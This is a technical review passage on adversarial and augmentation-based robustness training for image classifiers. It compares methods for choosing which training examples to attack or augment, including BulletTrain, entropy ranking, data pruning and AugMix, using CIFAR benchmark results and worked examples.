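Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, chose the images to attack before robust training began. They first trained an ordinary classifier and measured the entropy of its predictions:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

One group of researchers measured an image's difficulty by the entropy of the network's prediction, averaged over all epochs. Entropy is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The researchers attacked the same set of images throughout training and used only clean versions of the others.

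Entropy does not depend on the label, so an image that the classifier confidently gets wrong has low entropy, like one that it confidently gets right. Both would come late in a ranking that starts with the hardest images, while an image that it gets wrong with low confidence would come early.

The table gives Losch and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when they attacked the hardest images first. Their attacks could change each image by up to 0.5 in straight-line distance, so the robust accuracies are not comparable with those at 8/255.

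| Images attacked, of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 10,000 | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 15,000 | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 50,000 | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Making only half the attacks lowered robustness by just 2.7 points. A plausible reason is that training on some attacked images also makes the network more robust on others. When Losch and colleagues attacked only the cat images, the network reached 37.8% robust accuracy on the other nine classes, compared with almost zero without adversarial training. Attacking only the car images gave 17.1%.

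Attacking the easiest images first was much less effective. Like Wang and colleagues' fixed-set experiment on CIFAR-10, this version leaves the most difficult images clean, and it supports their finding under a stronger attack. But attacking a random set worked about as well as attacking the hardest images first, even though a random half leaves about half of the difficult images clean. The damage may therefore come from never attacking most of the difficult images, and attacking a good share of them may be enough to avoid most of it.

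Losch and colleagues also ranked CIFAR-100 images by BulletTrain's signed variance. With 25,000 images attacked, this ranking gave 38.1% robust accuracy, compared with 38.0% for entropy. If "hardest first" meant starting with the most negative values, the ranking prioritized confident mistakes, which is the opposite of what BulletTrain does.

Mendonça, Maroto and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training with informed data selection*, favour misclassified examples more directly. They attack every image in a batch, pool the clean and attacked versions, and update the network using only the half with the highest loss. The attacked versions of badly misclassified images are therefore among the most likely to be used.

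This saves almost no time, because the selection comes after most of the computation. Training for 200 epochs took 19,771 seconds instead of 20,200, about 2% less. In Asante and colleagues' retest on CIFAR-10, the method took about 24 minutes, longer than full PGD. When it kept only 20% of the examples, its clean accuracy fell to 44.66%, so training on high-loss examples alone seems to work poorly.

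### The rules side by side

The savings in the table are measured speedups unless it says otherwise. BulletTrain's row is for comparison.

| Method | Score | Extra cost | Misclassified examples | Saving | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BulletTrain | Signed variance of the prediction | One clean forward pass, already part of TRADES and MART | No attack | 2.2 times with TRADES | AutoAttack, in later papers |
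| Ye and colleagues | Size of the logit margin | Clean outputs | Attacked often if narrowly wrong | 1.29 times; much slower in the retest | PGD-40; PGD-50 in the retest |
| AGAT | Change in logits under augmentation | An altered copy and its forward pass | Attacked if the outputs are unstable | 1.16 times on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on Tiny-ImageNet | PGD-50 |
| Gupta and Narayan | Whether noise or lines change the class | Repeated forward passes every four epochs | Attacked if the wrong answer is unstable | 2.0 times, one-step training | No multi-step attack |
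| Friendly training | Prediction before each step | A check at each step | At most τ steps | Fewer steps, not timed | PGD-100 and Carlini–Wagner |
| Losch and colleagues | Average entropy | Training an ordinary classifier first | Attacked if the network was often uncertain | 1.8 times by pass count for half the images, before the extra training | AutoAttack |
| Mendonça and colleagues | Loss after the attack | None beyond the full attack | Favoured | 1.02 times | PGD-20; PGD-50 in the retest |

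### Removing examples altogether

Data pruning saves more compute per image, because a removed image needs neither an attack nor a weight update. But the network can no longer learn from the clean version of that image, which BulletTrain keeps. Lee and colleagues found that removing a few hard examples can make a network more robust. Removing enough to save much time, however, usually lowers accuracy.

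Li and colleagues periodically selected the 30% of CIFAR-10 training images whose combined gradient best matched that of the full set. This made TRADES training 3.0 times as fast as using all the images, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.06% to 42.19%. BulletTrain's speedup was smaller, but its accuracy fell by only about one point. Li and colleagues also combined BulletTrain with a rule that selects images based on performance on held-out images. This made training 5.66 times as fast, but accuracy was only 40.77%.

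Some rules remove images from training altogether. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) removes images once, early in training, and then continues with a one-step attack. On CIFAR-10, removing the images with the lowest loss badly damaged both clean and robust accuracy, while removing those with the highest loss mainly reduced clean accuracy. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (Ramesh, Roy and colleagues, 2025) accordingly keeps only easy images, meaning those whose loss changes little, on average over training, when the pixels change slightly. With TRADES, this gave up to 5% higher robust accuracy than other ways of choosing a subset.

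This seems to conflict with Losch and colleagues, who got the worst results by attacking easy images first. But their runs kept easy images in training even when those images were not attacked, whereas pruning removes them completely. A network may need to see the easy images without needing all of them to be attacked, which is consistent with BulletTrain's light treatment of robust examples.

### What random subsets show

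A random subset is the natural control for any selection rule. If it does equally well, the saving comes from attacking fewer examples, and choosing them by a score has no added benefit. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), a survey of methods for choosing training subsets, notes that random selection requires no computation and often performs competitively, because large datasets contain many redundant examples. Random selection tends to fall behind when more than 90% of the data is removed.

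Random selection can outperform a loss-based rule in adversarial training. Kaufmann and colleagues compared it with removing equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss images from CIFAR-10. With 60% of the data removed, random selection gave 33.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the loss-based rule gave 25.32%. Training on all the data gave 44.59%.

Nieth, Altstidl and colleagues (2024), in *Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation*, scored images by how much their predictions fluctuated during an earlier adversarial training run and kept the highest-scoring ones. The table shows their AutoAttack results for WideResNet-28-10 at a budget of 8/255. For the last row, they started from two million synthetic images and used a version of the score that keeps the classes balanced.

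| Training data | Kept by score | Kept at random |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 25% removed | 52.58% | 47.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 50% removed | 41.04% | 44.93% |
| Generated images, 50% removed | 63.56% | 63.13% |

Removing a quarter of the images by score helped, but removing half hurt. With a million generated images left, how they were chosen hardly mattered. At that size, selecting by score without class balancing did slightly worse than random selection, at 62.29%.

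A bad selection rule can do much worse than chance, but it is harder to find one that reliably does better. AGAT did better than chance on four datasets, but the baselines were weak and the evaluation did not include AutoAttack. Losch and colleagues suggest that closeness to the boundary matters less than variety among the attacked images. A random subset preserves that variety, while a strict ranking can fill the subset with similar examples.

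Random subsets can also look worse than they are if training is unstable. In Asante and colleagues' experiments, attacking a random 20% of examples gave higher robust accuracy than attacking a random 30% on all four datasets. Attacking more examples should not normally reduce robustness, so the reported variation between runs may understate the uncertainty.

None of these controls tests BulletTrain's central rule of skipping misclassified examples. A suitable control would skip the attack on a random 18% of each batch, the average share BulletTrain skipped in its TRADES run, whether or not the examples were misclassified. If robust accuracy were the same as when training skips the misclassified examples, skipping attacks would still save compute, but negative margins would not explain why accuracy didn't suffer.

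## Does the argument hold for random corruptions as well as attacks?

Hua and colleagues also apply BulletTrain to training against random corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. They augment only the predicted boundary examples and leave misclassified and robust examples clean. This cut training time by about 40% with little or no loss of accuracy. But their reason for skipping misclassified examples is weaker here, because a random change can make an example easier to classify as well as harder.

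### AugMix and its consistency loss

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the training method that BulletTrain speeds up. The method makes an altered copy of an image by running it through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotating or shifting. It then blends the three results using random weights and blends that mixture with the original. The blending adds variety while keeping the image recognisable.

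AugMix makes two such copies and trains the network to give similar predictions for all three versions. The loss for one example is

$$L(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_1;\, p_2)$$

where L is the ordinary classification loss on the clean image, and p_orig, p₁ and p₂ are the network's probabilities for the clean image and its two copies. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average M:

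$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{3}(p_{\text{orig}} + p_1 + p_2)$$

Hua and colleagues leave the last KL term out of this formula, apparently by mistake. AugMix sets the weight λ to 12, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021).

The consistency loss triples the compute needed for training because all three versions of each image need a forward and a backward pass. Making the copies takes no passes through the network, whereas in PGD training the search for perturbations uses most of the compute. Comparing the clean image with only one copy would require passes for only two versions, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that this worked less well.

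BulletTrain tests AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, versions of the usual test sets with 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption at five levels of severity. These corruptions are kept out of training, so AugMix never adds noise or blur, or changes the brightness or contrast. This weakens the parallel with adversarial training, where the training and test perturbations usually have the same size limit. BulletTrain counts an image as robust if it withstands AugMix's rotations and shifts, but the network could still misclassify a blurred version.

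Adversarial training helped little against these corruptions. On CIFAR-10-C, WideResNet-40-2, the network that Hua and colleagues later used, had an error rate of 26.2% with adversarial training, 26.9% with standard training and 11.2% with AugMix. On CIFAR-100-C, adversarial training did worse than standard training.

### When a random change corrects a mistake

In the four-point example, the misclassified point (0.3, 0.4) has a score of −1.5. The attack always lowers the score, to −2.5, so it never produces a correctly classified version. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 is added to each coordinate instead, the score shifts with a standard deviation of 1, and about 7% of the noisy versions are classified correctly.

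Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give the general relationship for a linear classifier:

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here d is the straight-line distance to the boundary, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and μ is the share of noisy variants that cross the boundary. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They use the formula for correctly classified images, but it works equally well for misclassified ones. The point (0.3, 0.4) is 0.21 from the boundary, or 1.5 standard deviations, which gives the same 7%.

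The table compares random shifts with the attack. The last two columns show the average increase in logistic loss from the random shifts and the increase from the attack.

| Point | Clean score | Random variants on the correct side | Loss added by random shifts | Loss added by the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | −4 | 0.003% | 0.011 | 0.989 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | −1.5 | 7% | 0.075 | 0.877 |
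| (0.55, 0.55) | 0.5 | 69% | 0.108 | 0.500 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | over 99.99% | 0.004 | 0.011 |

Half of the random variants of any point score higher than the original, so they are easier to classify. The average loss still rises slightly, because a fall in the score adds more logistic loss than an equal rise removes. Random shifts make almost no difference to the loss for the badly misclassified point (0.1, 0.1), so little is lost by training on it unchanged. But for the slightly misclassified point (0.3, 0.4), they add about 70% as much loss as they do for the boundary point. If random variants are useful for examples just on the right side of the boundary, this calculation gives little reason to skip them for examples just on the wrong side.

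With noise, whether an example belongs to the boundary group also depends partly on chance. The point (0.55, 0.55) ends up on the wrong side in 31% of draws, so it would count as a boundary example in those draws and as a robust one in the rest.

Random noise is less likely to push a real image across the decision boundary than the size of the noise suggests. Ford and colleagues calculate that noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a straight-line distance of 5.54. Yet if a linear classifier gets only 1% of the noisy versions wrong, the boundary is 0.23 from the original image. Nearly all the movement is parallel to the boundary, so even heavy noise may rarely move a misclassified image to the correct side.

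Experiments on trained networks confirm that random changes can correct mistakes. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) averaged a network's predictions over 30 flipped, cropped and rescaled versions of each test image. For ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the predicted labels that changed became wrong, but accuracy rose because the averaging corrected more mistakes than it introduced. The result doesn't show how often a single version corrects a mistake, since the predictions were averaged over many.

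*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations* (2019) reports that transforming an image often changes a network's output if the image was misclassified, but usually doesn't if it was classified correctly. However, the new output for a misclassified image may just be another wrong class.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) helps explain the difference. Kalita and Singh prove that a change to an image can alter the predicted class only if the gap between the two highest logits is at most √2 times the size of the resulting change in the logits. They also applied six mild changes, such as a two-degree rotation and slight blurring, to several image datasets. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change in the logits predicted mistakes hardly better than chance. Misclassified images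 therefore seem to change predicted class more often mainly because their gaps are smaller. This favours choosing examples by the size of the margin, as Ye and colleagues do for attacks, over skipping all those with a negative margin.

Some mistakes persist when images are altered. On a set of retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's networks was only 62.9% accurate but kept its original prediction in 91.3% of tests. Even if every prediction that changed had originally been wrong, the network would have repeated the same mistake on at least three-quarters of the altered copies of misclassified scans. AugMix alters images more strongly, so it might correct more mistakes.

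### Rewarding a stable wrong answer

AugMix compares only the clean image's prediction with the label. Its consistency loss, like the corresponding term in TRADES, can therefore reward the model for repeating a wrong prediction across versions of an image. The table shows the loss for made-up predictions over three classes, with the correct class listed first and λ = 12.

| Clean image | First copy | Second copy | Classification loss | Weighted consistency loss | Total |
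|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 1.204 | 0 | 1.204 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.545 | 1.749 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

When the network gets one copy right, the total loss rises from 1.204 to 1.749. Training can then lower the consistency loss by making the correct prediction more like the two wrong ones. This is a better reason to skip misclassified examples than the argument about harder versions. Skipping them removes only their consistency loss.

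But training can also reduce the loss by moving the two wrong predictions toward the correct one, and the classification loss pushes them the same way. A correctly classified copy could therefore help the network correct its prediction for the clean image. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger on misclassified examples in AugMix.

A consistency loss ignores the label, which can be an advantage when the label is wrong. *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise* (2021) found that as networks memorised wrong labels, their predictions became less consistent around the mislabelled images than around the others. A consistency loss should therefore make wrong labels harder to memorise. BulletTrain removes that protection from images like the cat labelled "dog", because it treats them as misclassified.

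Another option is to train only on the easier noisy copies. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) does this for images on which the network has low confidence. It draws several noisy copies of each image and keeps those with the lowest loss, always using at least one. Like A3T, this method gives the network an easier version of a difficult example, whereas BulletTrain applies either the full augmentation or none.

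### BulletTrain's results with AugMix

Hua and colleagues sorted the examples by signed prediction variance, as they did for attacks, and applied the consistency loss only to predicted boundary examples. These made up 35% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 36% on CIFAR-100. The table compares accuracy on the corrupted test sets.

| Training method | Passes per image | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
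| AugMix | 3 | 88.8% | 64.0% |
| AugMix without the consistency loss | 1 | 86.9% | 60.2% |
| AugMix with BulletTrain | 1.7 | 88.8% | 63.6% |

BulletTrain matched AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and lost 0.4 points on CIFAR-100-C. Every image needs one pass and each boundary example needs two more, so the expected speedup on CIFAR-10 is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.35), or about 1.76, slightly above the measured 1.7. Training time fell from 1.82 to 1.08 hours on CIFAR-10 and from 1.84 to 1.10 hours on CIFAR-100.

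These results support the overall method but not the specific claim about misclassified examples, because BulletTrain skipped misclassified and robust examples together. The MNIST experiment with attacks tested each group separately, but Hua and colleagues report no such test for AugMix. On CIFAR-100, the small loss could come from skipping either group or from variation between runs.

They also don't report how many of the skipped examples were misclassified. Skipping a share F of the images gives a speedup of 3/(3 − 2F), so skipping only misclassified examples would give a speedup of 1.07 if they averaged 10% of the images and 1.15 if they averaged 20%. AugMix's WideResNet-40-2 finished with a clean test error of 4.9% on CIFAR-10, so probably few examples were misclassified late in training. As with attacks, most of the saving on CIFAR-10 probably came from robust examples.

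The 35% share doesn't measure how many images AugMix's changes can make the network misclassify, because the scaling factor γ moves some robust examples into the boundary group. If the AugMix runs used the same γ of 0.8 as the main attack experiments, that group would settle at no less than a fifth of the correctly classified images even if the network classified every altered copy correctly.

BulletTrain might handle random corruptions better, with little extra computation, if it trained on an altered copy of each skipped example instead of the clean image. AugMix without a consistency loss trains on one altered copy of each image and reached 86.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with the 73.1% that Hendrycks and colleagues report for standard training. BulletTrain would still need a forward pass on each clean image to sort it, which would reduce the speedup from 1.76 to about 1.57. Comparing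 this version with the original would show whether misclassified examples benefit from augmentation even without a consistency loss.

### Harder copies and newer selection methods

Random augmentation may produce too few difficult copies. *AugMax* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) examined a trained network's representations of augmented images and found very few AugMix copies near the decision boundaries. Its method still chooses the operations at random but sets the blending weights to maximise the loss. Combined with a new normalisation layer, it raised accuracy over earlier methods by 3.03 points on CIFAR-10-C and 3.49 on CIFAR-100-C. Without the new layer, it improved only slightly on AugMix. On ImageNet, it took about 1.5 times as long to train as AugMix. Like the attacks in BulletTrain's argument, AugMax deliberately makes examples harder, but it does so for every example, so its results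 don't show whether misclassified ones need it.

In *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) choose which images to augment by giving higher scores to those with few close neighbours in the network's internal representation. Many of these images lie near the boundaries between classes. To avoid choosing mislabelled or damaged images, they multiply this score by a measure of how well the image matches its label according to CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text. A correctly labelled image can therefore still rank highly when the current network gets it wrong, whereas BulletTrain can't distinguish such an image from a mislabelled or damaged one.

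Yang and colleagues' method trains only on the selected images. On ImageNet, using 60% of the images cut total computing time from 140 to 88.2 GPU-hours and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 76.9%. Augmentation may account for part of the gain. On Tiny-ImageNet, selecting 70% of the images gave 49.4% accuracy, compared with 45.0% for all the images without augmentation and 52.0% for all the images with it. The researchers tested robustness on unusual and difficult images, and with training sets that contained corrupted images, but not on a corrupted test set such as ImageNet-C.

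Other methods adjust the augmentation but don't skip examples. *Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) adjusts each image's augmentation to its measured difficulty, and warns that concentrating only on hard images can distort the training distribution. *ActiveAugment* (2026) chooses among altered copies by how informative the network's predictions for them are. Neither paper tests whether misclassified examples can stay clean without reducing corruption robustness.

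The consistency loss may be unnecessary with newer augmentations. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines generated images, random changes of artistic style and simple augmentations. Adding AugMix's consistency loss to this mix tripled the number of images in training but did not significantly improve robustness. Without that loss, each image needs only one pass, so BulletTrain has no extra passes to skip.
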